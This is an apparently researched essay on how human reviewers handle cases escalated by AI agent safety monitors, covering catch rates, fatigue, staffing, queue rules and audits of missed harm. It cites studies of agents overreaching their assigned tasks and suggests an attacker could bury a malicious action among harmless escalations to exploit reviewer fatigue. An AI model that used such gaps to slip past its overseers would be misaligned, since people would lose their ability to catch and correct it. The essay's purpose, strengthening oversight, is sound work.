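Human approval did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Some decided whether to approve each action, some relied on automated review, and some wrote standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. The published counts imply that participants who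 decided on each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, about the same as automated review, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study.

The standing rules blocked only about 40%. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the task. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

The two studies measured different things. Yan's participants practiced on examples first, and some may have been happy with an action they had not requested. They also saw few prompts, more than a third of which involved overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

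### Reviewers who rarely see harm

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in the miss rate when targets were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

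Reading an agent's commands is a different task from searching an image, so these miss rates may not apply. But only 1.7% of the cases in the invented monitor's queue are harmful, which is in the range where the effect appears. A developer who tests reviewers on a set where half the cases are harmful will probably overestimate their catch rate.

Measuring reviewers' catch rate properly requires putting known harmful cases into the real queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. The added cases should be about as hard as real escalations, because obvious ones would inflate the result. There should also be few of them, so that they don't noticeably change the share of harmful cases reviewers see. Adding 350 a day would double that share, whereas adding 20 a day would barely change it and would provide 100 test cases in five working days. If reviewers caught 90 of those, the 95% confidence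 interval for their catch rate would run from about 82% to 95%.

Inserting test cases may not make reviewers any better. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to improve detection. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback succeeded, and they also increased false alarms.

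Long queues could make the problem worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 cases and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a floor of 20%. Escalating all 125 coding-agent actions let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while escalating 64% of the actions let through 42%. An attacker could exploit this by burying a malicious action among harmless ones that also trigger review. The simulated results follow from the assumed fatigue, which Turan did not fit to real people. Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% suggests that reviewers do become less reliable as they review more cases, but it is little evidence of how fast a trained reviewer would tire.

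### Handing over the cases that people judge better

A monitor's uncertainty is not enough reason to escalate if reviewers are imperfect. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognizing a type of melanoma without pigment. An ordinary reject option would send those cases to a doctor, but the model should decide if the doctor is even worse at them.

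In their method, learning to defer, the penalty for passing a case to a person is the loss from that person's decision, which varies from case to case. Ordinary rejection applies the same penalty every time. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent when the person's loss is constant, as it would be for a reviewer who is always right. Ordinary rejection thus makes the same assumption as the collaborative metrics above.

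Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all errors are equally bad. The system should hand over case *x* when

probability of the monitor's best label given *x* ≤ probability that the person is right given *x*

A monitor should pass a case to a human reviewer when the reviewer is more likely to judge it correctly. For example, it should keep a case it classifies with 70% confidence if people are right on only 60% of similar cases, but hand over one it classifies with 95% confidence if a specialist would be right 99% of the time. The reviewer's advantage over the monitor is the human counterpart of the delegation value that Pona and colleagues estimate for a stronger model.

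Mozannar and Sontag train a single model with one output for each label and another for "defer". They prove that their training objective leads to the rule above, given enough data and a flexible enough model. In a test on 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, they simulated a moderator who was less reliable on tweets in African-American English. The combined system was 92.9% accurate, compared with about 89.5% for a classifier alone. A system that estimated the classifier's and the moderator's reliability separately was 92.4% accurate.

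That second approach had a problem that did not show up in its accuracy. The classifier's false-alarm rates differed by 23 percentage points between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. Pairing the classifier with a simulated moderator who was equally reliable on both groups widened the gap to 45 points. Developers therefore need to measure error rates by group for the whole system, even if they have already checked each part.

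For safety monitors, the rule also has to include costs. Suppose a miss costs 1,000 units, a false block 5 and a review 1, as in the earlier invented example. If reviewers catch a fraction *r* of harmful actions and never block harmless ones, escalating an action with probability *p* of harm has an expected cost of 1 + 1,000(1 − *r*)*p*. When *r* is below about 20%, either allowing or blocking the action has a lower expected cost than escalating it, whatever the value of *p*. A developer with these costs and reviewers who catch 13.6% of harmful actions should therefore not escalate to people.

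Delegation value and learning to defer both require records of the second judge's decisions, including those on cases the monitor would normally decide itself. Both papers simulated at least some of their decision-makers.

### Telling reviewers that the monitor abstained

Most simulations assume that people judge an escalated case as they would have judged it without a monitor. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), with 198 people who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Each person saw 80 photographs on which a model had deferred, chosen so that the model was right on half of them. The researchers varied whether participants learned that the model had deferred and whether they saw its prediction.

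Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the model and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made people concentrate harder. Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy, mainly on photographs where the model was wrong. On those photographs, accuracy was close to chance without the prediction and fell to 41.9% when people saw the prediction but weren't told that the model had deferred.

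These figures are also far below the 96% accuracy of individual volunteers who had labelled photographs from the same project. The participants were different people and saw unusually hard photographs, but a monitor also escalates hard cases.

Telling reviewers that the system has deferred to them can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients described in short case histories. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and an AI system gave a prediction for each condition. In one group, the system withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

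| On the conditions with mostly wrong predictions | No AI | Predictions shown | AI deferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for one condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, especially with predictions for the other conditions on the same screen. In Bondi's experiment, people answered only one question per photograph, so they had no other predictions to rely on.

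If a monitor scores several kinds of harm and the review screen shows low scores for fraud and self-harm but "no verdict" for cyberattacks, reviewers may conclude that the case is probably fine. A safer starting point is to tell reviewers that the monitor abstained, hide its tentative verdict and require an explicit answer for each category. Developers should then measure the catch rate with that exact screen, because changing the wording can change the result.

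### When reviewers disagree

A catch rate also depends on someone's decision about which cases are harmful. Kivlichan and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that more training data can reduce from uncertainty that comes from people interpreting the same comment differently. Escalation can help with the first kind, but with the second it replaces the monitor's prediction with one reviewer's opinion.

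Suppose 60% of qualified reviewers would block an action and 40% would allow it. If the majority defines the correct answer, a randomly chosen reviewer will be "wrong" 40% of the time, even if every reviewer is careful. Training reviewers may not lower this figure unless it also makes the policy clearer.

Turan gives a rough idea of how common such disputes might be for coding agents. Three language models, told to play cautious, pragmatic or compliance-minded reviewers, rated the same 125 actions, which Turan had weighted toward hard cases. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One rated 87 actions safe, while another rated only 45 safe. This shows how much attitudes to risk can matter, but it doesn't measure how much real reviewers differ.

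To measure disagreement among real reviewers, a developer can have at least two people independently judge a random sample of escalated cases. If the reviewers often disagree, the developer should report their catch rate on clearly harmful cases separately from disputed ones. Otherwise, a low catch rate could reflect either careless reviewers or a policy that is unclear about what to block, and adding reviewers would not fix either problem.

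## How many reviewers escalation requires

The invented monitor escalates only 2.035% of its traffic, but that is 20,350 cases a day. Assuming each case takes a reviewer five minutes, a day's cases would take 101,750 minutes to review. A day has 1,440 minutes, so this would require 70.7 reviewers working 24 hours a day.

### Why 71 reviewers are too few

Seventy-one reviewers would be enough if cases arrived at even intervals and each took exactly five minutes. Real cases arrive irregularly, so some reviewers sit idle in quiet spells, and they cannot save that time for the next rush.

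The Erlang C model, which comes from the study of telephone exchanges, estimates how long cases wait. It assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly around their average (following an exponential distribution), and that every case stays in one queue until a reviewer is free. Let *a* be the average number of busy reviewers, here 70.7, and *c* the number on duty, which must be larger than *a*. With

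*W* = (*a*ᶜ/*c*!) · *c*/(*c* − *a*)

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

the probability that a case has to wait is *W*/(*S* + *W*). The average wait, counting cases that don't wait at all, is that probability times the review time, divided by *c* − *a*.

| Reviewers on duty | Share of their time spent reviewing | Cases that wait | Average wait |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 71 | 99.5% | 95% | 14 minutes |
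| 72 | 98% | 82% | 3 minutes |
| 75 | 94% | 51% | 35 seconds |
| 80 | 88% | 20% | 6 seconds |
| 85 | 83% | 6% | 1 second |

A common shortcut is the square-root rule, which sets the number of reviewers on duty at *a* + β√*a*. If every case got a reviewer immediately, the number under review at any moment would vary around *a* with a standard deviation of √*a*, so β is the number of standard deviations of spare capacity. With β = 1, the rule gives 70.7 + 8.4 = 79.1, which rounds up to 80 reviewers.

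Keeping 80 people on duty all week takes 80 × 168 = 13,440 hours. An employee who reviews for six hours a shift, five shifts a week, provides 30 hours, so the developer needs 448 employees, or 5.6 for each position. If vacations and training limit employees to 46 weeks of work a year, the number rises to about 506. Second opinions, hidden test cases and audits of unreviewed cases would add work.

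### Letting a stronger model settle most cases

Suppose a stronger model settles 90% of the escalated cases and passes the other 2,035 to human reviewers. These cases keep 7.1 reviewers busy. By the square-root rule, the developer then needs 10 reviewers on duty, which requires 56 employees instead of 448.

The smaller team needs proportionally more spare capacity. Ten reviewers are 42% more than the workload of 7.1, whereas 80 are only 13% more than 70.7. Even so, the average wait under Erlang C is 24 seconds with the small team and 6 seconds with the large one. Splitting a queue therefore requires more reviewers. If the original 20,350 cases fell into ten equal groups, each requiring reviewers with a different language or specialty, the developer would need ten teams of 10, or 100 people on duty and 560 employees.

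The estimate of 56 employees also depends on review time staying the same. A stronger model will probably settle the easy cases and leave the slow ones to reviewers. If the remaining cases take ten minutes each, the developer needs 18 reviewers on duty and about 101 employees.

The model's own mistakes belong in the error table. Suppose it wrongly allows 10% of the harmful cases it decides itself and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones, the same rates as in the earlier cascade.

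| | Blocked by the stronger model | Allowed by the stronger model | Passed to reviewers | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 252 | 28 | 70 | 350 |
| Harmless | 361 | 17,674 | 1,965 | 20,000 |
| Total | 613 | 17,702 | 2,035 | 20,350 |

With perfect reviewers, system recall would now be 92.2% instead of 95%, because the stronger model allows 28 harmful actions that no reviewer sees. But real reviewers might have missed some of the 280 harmful cases that the stronger model now settles. If they would have missed more than 10% of them, the stronger model reduces both the number of misses and the number of reviewers needed.

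### Thresholds, review times and surges

Moving the thresholds changes the number of reviewers needed, roughly in proportion to the number of escalated cases. The table shows how many are needed at the monitor's other settings, under the same assumptions and with reviewers handling every escalation.

| Escalation rate | Cases a day | Reviewers on duty | Employees | Harmful actions the monitor allows |
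|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 22 | 123 | 150 |
| 2.035% | 20,350 | 80 | 448 | 50 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 366 | 2,050 | 10 |

The second setting takes 325 more employees than the first. The third takes about 1,600 more than the second, for a smaller reduction in misses. The price of a review in the cost-based band should include reviewers' idle time and the shifts they don't spend reviewing.

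Review time matters as much as the threshold. If reviewers take ten minutes per case instead of five, the developer needs 154 reviewers on duty and 862 on staff. If they take two and a half minutes, 42 on duty and 235 on staff are enough, but hurried reviewers may catch less. A developer who reports a catch rate should therefore also report the average time reviewers spent on each case.

The square-root rule provides slack for random variation around a known average, but a product launch or a coordinated attack can cause much larger variation. Eighty reviewers can handle 960 cases an hour, and 848 normally arrive. If escalations double for two hours, about 1,470 cases pile up, and a case arriving at the end of the surge waits around an hour and a half. Because the team can clear only 112 more cases an hour than normally arrive, the backlog takes another 13 hours to clear.

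Agents can also break the assumption that cases arrive independently. One agent stuck in a loop can send hundreds of similar cases in a few minutes. Grouping these into one review would cut the workload, but the developer would then need to state whether the escalation rate counts actions or groups.

### What happens to a case while it waits

While an escalated action waits for review, the system can hold it, allow it or block it. The choice has little effect when the average wait is six seconds, but it changes the error rates when reviewers can't keep up.

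Suppose only 60 reviewers are on duty. They can judge 17,280 cases a day, so 3,070 go unreviewed. If these are a random 15% of the queue, they include about 53 harmful actions. The table assumes that reviewers catch 90% of the harmful actions they see and never block harmless ones.

| Reviewers and default | Misses | Miss rate | Harmless actions blocked | False-alarm rate | Cases added to the backlog each day |
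|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 85 | 8.5% | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0 |
| 60, allow the rest | 133 | 13.3% | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0 |
| 60, block the rest | 80 | 8.0% | 4,017 | 0.40% | 0 |
| 60, hold the rest | 80 | 8.0% | 1,000 | 0.10% | 3,070 |

The monitor and its thresholds are the same in every row of the table. Blocking the unreviewed cases gives a lower miss rate than full staffing does, so publishing only the miss rate would make understaffing the queue look like a safety improvement. Holding the unreviewed cases also keeps both error rates low, but only because the table leaves those cases undecided. After a week, the whole team would need 30 hours to clear the backlog. Users will not wait that long for an agent to continue, so the system will eventually have to allow or block the held actions.

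Reviewing the cases with the highest scores first would leave fewer harmful actions unreviewed. The default for unreviewed cases can also depend on the action. It makes sense to hold a deletion or payment that nobody can reverse, but a system can allow a change to a backed-up file and undo it later.

Some monitors allow actions by default because they run alongside the agent instead of checking each action before it runs. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system for developers who build agents on the company's models. It reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously and can stop the conversation, but this doesn't undo any action that has already finished.

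The system's abilities also depend on how the developer connects to the model. It can block further execution for some types of request but only send an alert for others. It doesn't cover requests made through the older Chat Completions interface. The reported share of monitored traffic for such a system should separate traffic the monitor can stop from traffic it can only flag. An alert marked as paused means only that the system registered a block, and OpenAI warns that the agent may not have stopped. Counting paused requests would overstate how much harm the system prevented.

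### Escalating less when the queue is long

Fixed thresholds send the same kinds of cases to reviewers whether the queue is empty or full. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) propose a rule that takes the queue into account. In their model, an AI system sorts posts into types, such as text or video, and is given the average harm of each type. Only a reviewer can tell whether a particular post is harmful. The system keeps or removes each new post based on its type and decides whether to send it for review. The system's first decision stands while a post waits.

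Each post attracts views for ℓ periods. Let *r* be the expected loss per period from leaving the system's decision uncorrected. The total expected loss is *r*ℓ for a post that never gets a review, and *r* times the smaller of *d* and ℓ for a post that gets one after *d* periods. Sending a post for review therefore reduces the expected loss from that post but makes later posts wait longer.

Their rule, BACID, sends a post for review only if

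β*r*ℓ ≥ *Q*

where *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting and β is 1/√(*K*ℓ) when there are *K* types with equal lifetimes. With two types and a lifetime of 200 periods, β is 1/20. The system then sends a post with an *r* of 0.5 for review if at most five of its type are waiting, but one with an *r* of 0.1 only if at most one is. When a reviewer becomes free, they take the oldest post from the longest queue, after weighting each queue by how quickly reviewers can judge that type.

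One of the paper's examples shows how badly a fixed policy can do. One post arrives each period, and reviewers can judge one every two periods on average. If the system sends them every post and they work in order of arrival, the queue grows until each review comes after the post's lifetime ends. The loss per post then approaches what it would be with no reviewers, even though the reviewers are always busy. Sending only half the posts would let reviewers judge most of those in time.

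Lykouris and Weng compare each policy with an idealized one in which reviewers have the same capacity but judge the chosen posts without delay. They prove that BACID's extra loss grows at most with the square root of the longest lifetime, while the extra loss from fixed thresholds can grow in proportion to it. They also simulated 500,000 periods in which the number of reviewers alternated between nine and two, enough to judge about 63% of posts overall. BACID's extra loss stayed close to zero. Five simpler policies did much worse, including one that adjusted to the planned number of reviewers but did not account for the queue.

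The rule can fail if the system also has to learn from reviewers' decisions which types are harmful. In another example, text posts arrive first and fill their queue. Reviewers take from this longer queue and never reach the videos, so the system has no evidence about the videos and keeps them all, although 95% are harmful. The remedy is to reserve a place at the front of the queue for one post of a type the system cannot yet classify confidently.

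The model assumes that reviewers are always right, that each post's lifetime is known to the system, and that a post does equal harm in every period. These assumptions fit posts better than agents' actions, since a database is lost as soon as an agent deletes it. While an action is on hold, the only harm is the user's lost time, so *r* would have to measure something else.

If the developer raises the lower threshold above its calibrated value when reviewers are busy, the bound on the miss rate described earlier no longer applies. Lowering the upper threshold instead shortens the queue without adding misses, but it blocks more harmless actions. Either way, the developer should report error rates separately for busy and quiet periods, because an average would hide the hours when an attack is most likely to succeed.

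### Alerts from OpenAI's internal agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents it uses internally. Over five months, a monitor based on one of its strongest models read tens of millions of trajectories, the records of what an agent did during a task, and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. That is at most one alert per 10,000 trajectories, and about seven alerts a day.

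Even if each alert took an hour to investigate, seven a day would keep an average of only 0.3 reviewers busy. But having one person available at all times takes 5.6 employees, so at this volume the number of staff needed depends on the required response time rather than the workload. The company sends more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 further actions in that time.

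The low number of alerts depends on both the agents' behavior and how severe a problem must be for the monitor to raise an alert. It doesn't measure how many alerts were correct, how long people spent on them, or how many harmful trajectories raised no alert. The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but if there were 20 million trajectories in total, the unmonitored 0.1% would be 20,000, or 20 times the number of alerts.

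### What large platforms disclose

Social media companies run much larger review operations. Lykouris and Weng cite 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Working 30 productive hours a week, those reviewers could judge about 0.04% of the posts at five minutes a case, or 0.4% at 30 seconds a case.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish reports on their moderation. According to the European Commission, these reports should include the number of items taken down and the accuracy and error rate of the platform's automated systems. The largest platforms must also describe their moderation teams and the languages those teams cover.

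TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down 41% from 6,354 in 2024 (Drecksler, 2026). It removed about 104 million items in those six months, 94.1% of them automatically, without human review. The other 5.9% is not an escalation rate, because it excludes items that moderators reviewed and kept. The removals that weren't automatic averaged about 34,000 a day. At five minutes each, they would take less than a fifth of the moderators' time under the shift pattern assumed above. Moderators presumably spend much of the rest on appeals and on items they leave up, but the number of those cases can't be worked out from the removal count.

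Global Dating Insights reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions in the second half of 2025 as correct. If the same rate applied to the roughly 98 million automated removals in the next six months, about 2.3 million would have been wrong. The 97.6% covers only content on which the system acted, so it doesn't measure how much harmful content stayed up. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, found that Facebook, TikTok and others were systematically failing to enforce their own rules on hate speech, according to Davies (2026), which suggests that some harmful content did stay up. Its cases come from people who chose to complain, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate either.

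Appeals give a very different impression of accuracy. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them under the act. Users are more likely to appeal decisions that look wrong, so the overall error rate could be much lower. A low reversal rate can be just as hard to interpret. *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple reversed 8 of 370 account terminations on appeal, which could mean that nearly all the terminations were justified or that appeals rarely succeed.

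Total staff numbers also don't show gaps between languages. In 2024, TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares staff with estimated content on six platforms and finds far fewer moderators per unit of content in Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic than in English. Reviewers can only handle cases in languages they read, so developers should calculate workload and waiting times separately for each language.

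Platforms became easier to compare in early 2026, when they first had to use a common template for their reports. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) notes that earlier reports differed in their formats, labels and categories. Platforms and regulators were still discussing problems with data quality and inconsistent reporting at a meeting on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

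To judge whether a platform or monitor has enough reviewers, readers would need the number of cases sent for review each hour, the average review time and the number of reviewers on duty. To see how a shortage affects safety, they would also need a measure of the longest waits, such as the time within which 95% of cases get a decision, and the number of cases the system allowed or blocked by default because no reviewer reached them.

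## Estimating errors among the cases no one reviews

Adding reviewers would not catch the 50 harmful actions that the invented monitor allows each day, because allowed actions never reach a reviewer. A real developer would know only that the monitor allowed 978,050 actions, and would have to label some of them to estimate how many were harmful.

### Verification bias

Suppose people label every escalated action and, with a little extra work, every blocked one. They find 950 harmful actions, of which the monitor blocked 600 and escalated 350. If escalated actions count as caught, recall on the labelled cases is 100%. True recall is 95%, because the monitor also allowed 50 harmful actions. Recall on the labelled cases would still be 100% if the monitor had allowed 5,000, because no allowed action has a label.

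Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors order expensive or invasive follow-up tests mainly for patients whose first test was positive. A study that includes only patients with results from both tests therefore contains few of the people whose disease the first test missed.

Labelling some of the allowed cases does not remove the bias if the developer pools all the labels. Suppose a random sample of 100,000 allowed actions contains 5 harmful ones, about as many as expected. Pooling gives a recall of 950 / 955, or 99.5%, which is still too high because the labels cover every blocked and escalated action but only a tenth of the allowed ones.

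*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes an early correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983. It takes the harmful share among the labelled cases with each verdict and applies it to all cases with that verdict:

corrected recall = *h*₁*N*₁ / (*h*₁*N*₁ + *h*₀*N*₀)

*N*₁ is the number of cases the monitor blocked or escalated, and *h*₁ is the share of the human-labelled ones that were harmful. *N*₀ and *h*₀ are the same quantities for allowed cases. Here *h*₁*N*₁ is 950 and *h*₀*N*₀ is 5/100,000 × 978,050, or about 49, so corrected recall is 95.1%.

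The correction assumes that, among cases with the same verdict, the chance of getting a label does not depend on whether the case is harmful. Random sampling ensures this, but labeling only the cases users complain about does not, because users are more likely to complain about harmful actions. If users complain about 1,000 allowed actions and 20 prove harmful, applying that 2% to all allowed actions overestimates misses, giving about 19,600 and a recall of under 5%. The correction can also underestimate misses, for instance if labelers skip long logs and harm is more common in them.

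A developer who knows what influenced which cases were chosen can apply the correction within each group. The 1,000 complaints would then count as 20 misses, and the estimate for the other 977,050 actions would come from a random sample.

### What a random audit can find

A random audit of 10,000 allowed actions covers about 1% of a day's total and contains, on average, 0.5 harmful actions. The table shows the most likely results.

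| Harmful actions found | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | Lower 95% bound on recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 100% | 76% |
| 1 | 31% | 98 | 91% | 67% |
| 2 | 8% | 196 | 83% | 61% |

The audit will most likely find no harmful actions, even if the monitor missed some. If 293 of the allowed actions were harmful, an audit of this size would find none of them 5% of the time. If it finds none, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that there were at most about 293 misses, and that the monitor caught or escalated at least 76% (950 / 1,243) of the harmful actions. An audit report should give this bound and the number of cases labelled, because "no harmful actions found" could equally describe an audit of 100 cases.

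Repeating the audit every day for 30 days would find about 15 harmful actions. The estimate would be 49 misses a day, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27 to 81, which would put recall between 92% and 97%. At five minutes per action, the labelling would take 25,000 hours. The average would also not show any change in the miss rate during the month.

Small labeling errors matter a lot when harm is this rare. If labelers wrongly call 0.1% of harmless actions harmful, an audit of 10,000 actions will produce about ten false findings and, on average, only half a real one. A second person can check each apparent miss with little extra work. Harmful actions labeled harmless are a bigger problem, because finding them would mean repeating the whole audit. The developer can instead hide some known harmful actions in the sample, as when testing reviewers, and measure how many the labelers catch.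 If they catch 80%, an estimate of 49 misses should be raised to about 61.

### Sampling by score

Most of the monitor's misses will probably score close to the lower threshold. Suppose the highest-scoring 5% of allowed actions, about 48,900, contain 40 of the 50 harmful ones. An audit of 10,000 of these would find about eight. The chance of finding none would be about 0.01%, compared with 60% if the 10,000 were drawn at random from all allowed actions. The developer could use the eight to retrain the monitor or to decide whether the lower threshold is too high.

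However, this audit would give the same result whether the other 929,150 allowed actions included 10 harmful ones or 1,000. A new type of attack that the monitor does not recognize could easily score near zero, so the sample must also include some low-scored cases.

The developer can sample the two groups at different rates and correct for this afterwards. If π is the chance that the audit included a particular action, the inverse-probability estimate is

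estimated misses = sum of 1/π over the harmful actions found

If an audit samples 5,000 actions from each group, a high-scored action has a 10.2% chance of being selected, so each harmful one found counts as 9.8 misses. A low-scored action has a 0.54% chance, so each harmful one found counts as 186. If the audit finds four harmful actions in the high-scored group and none in the low-scored group, the estimate is 39 misses. Finding a single harmful action in the low-scored group as well would raise the estimate to 225.

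Over many audits, the estimate averages out to the true number of misses, as long as every allowed action has some chance of being selected. If a group of actions has no chance of being selected, its misses never enter the sum, and the estimate is too low by an unknown amount.

The next table compares ways of dividing 10,000 labels between the groups. The standard error shows how far the estimate typically falls from its average.

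| Labels for the top-scored 5% | Labels for the rest | Harmful actions found, on average | Average estimate of misses | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 (random audit) | 9,500 | 0.5 | 50 | 70 |
| 3,150 | 6,850 | 2.7 | 50 | 44 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4.1 | 50 | 47 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 6.6 | 50 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 8.2 | 40 | 12 |

The audit in the last row finds the most harmful actions and has the smallest standard error, but its estimate leaves out every low-scored miss. The 8,000/2,000 split is no more precise than a random audit, because each low-scored miss it finds adds 465 to the estimate. The most precise split that covers both groups uses about two thirds of the labels on low-scored actions, although they contain only a fifth of the misses. This split is as precise as a random audit of about 25,000 actions. In general, the best sample size for each group is proportional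 to √(actions × misses), which the developer has to guess from earlier audits.

Sampling by score improves the estimate but can weaken the worst-case bound. If an audit of 5,000 low-scored actions finds no harmful ones, that group could still contain as many as 557 misses at 95% confidence. If a random audit of 10,000 actions finds none, the corresponding limit is 293 misses in total. A developer who wants a bound that does not depend on the score should sample at random.

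Reviewers can also search for errors using signals other than the monitor's score. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then judge whether the assistant had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for model behavior. Searching them doubles the number of violations found per label, but it barely helps estimate how common violations are. If a tenth of conversations had the signal, the best use of it would cut the labels needed for a given precision by only about 1%. By comparison, the top-scored actions in the invented example are 76 times as likely to be harmful as the rest.

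One of Sheahan's cases shows another advantage of auditing later. A user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and the assistant wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and lost their data. Auditors can use such hindsight but the monitor could not, so a report should separate misses that were detectable at the time from those that were not.

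### Other sources of labels

Audits of real traffic find so few harmful cases that developers also rely on labels from elsewhere.

| Source | What it can estimate | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | Miss rate on harm that someone noticed | Leaves out harm that nobody noticed |
| Employee reports | Miss rate on harm that staff noticed | Staff and monitor may notice the same cases |
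| Test cases inserted into live traffic | Miss rate and system recall on similar cases | Real harm may look different |
| Synthetic cases | Miss rate for each type of attack | Cases may be too clear-cut |
| Labels from a stronger model | Both error rates, as that model defines harm | The two models may share blind spots |

The first four supply mostly harmful cases, so they provide little information about false alarms. The simplest way to estimate the false-alarm rate is to label a sample of blocked actions, since 1,000 of the 1,600 are harmless.

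**Recorded incidents** are real, and a developer can replay them whenever the monitor changes. But if the monitor itself detected an incident, testing it on that incident is circular. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* describes a related problem in medicine called spectrum bias. Studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to include patients whose disease is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice. Such studies also cannot show how common the disease is, just as a collection of incidents can give a miss rate but not the number of misses a day.

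**Employee reports** come from people who may have noticed problems without the monitor's help. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026), the monitor OpenAI described in March 2026 flagged every interaction that employees had reported. How much this proves depends on the number of reports. If there were ten, a monitor that catches only 74% of such cases would have a 5% chance of flagging them all.

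Recall estimated from the cases people report will be too high if people and monitors tend to catch the same things, even when there are many reports. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, Claude Code's classifier blocked 96% of the dangerous commands that testers had caught, but only 89% of all the dangerous commands. A developer who knew only about the commands testers had caught would have put the classifier's miss rate at 4% instead of 11%.

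**Inserted test cases** give precise estimates with far fewer labels, because the developer already knows they are harmful. If the monitor allows 10 of 200, its miss rate on such cases is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4% to 9.0%. Because the cases go through the same queue as real ones, the developer can also use them to measure system recall, including the effects of reviewers' mistakes and of any defaults that apply when the queue is too long. The developer must make sure no inserted action runs. Like the cases used to test reviewers, inserted cases should be about as hard as real ones.

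**Synthetic cases** can cover kinds of harm that have not happened yet, and a developer can produce enough of them to measure each kind separately. They can also give a far better result than real traffic would, and a perfect score on one kind of harm does not show how often the monitor misses others. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. According to the same article, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure false-negative rates on open-ended real traffic.

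**Labels from a stronger model** can cover far more allowed actions than people could review. Suppose the model flags 90% of the harmful actions that the monitor allowed and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Running it on all 978,050 allowed actions would produce about 1,023 flags, 45 of them correct. By reviewing those flags, people could find 45 of the 50 misses while checking about a tenth as many actions as in the random audit. If the stronger model costs 100 times as much per action as the monitor, running it on every allowed action would cost about 100 times as much as running the monitor, while running it on a random 1% would roughly double the monitoring bill.

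The number of raw flags is a poor measure of misses because 96% of the flags are false. The 90% figure also needs separate evidence, because the allowed actions already got past a monitor and the stronger model may do worse on them than on an ordinary test set. A random sample of the actions that neither model flagged is the only direct check on what both missed. If people label the escalated actions while a model labels the allowed ones, the recall figure mixes two standards of harm.

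Sheahan tested three OpenAI models as judges against human experts' labels. GPT-5 detected problems better than o3, which did better than o1, and GPT-5's severity ratings were closer to the experts'. The test set contained a higher share of problem cases than real traffic does, so the judges' flags would be correct less often in practice. For the hypothetical stronger model above, the share of correct flags would drop from 99.9% on a balanced test set to 4.4% on the actions the monitor allowed.

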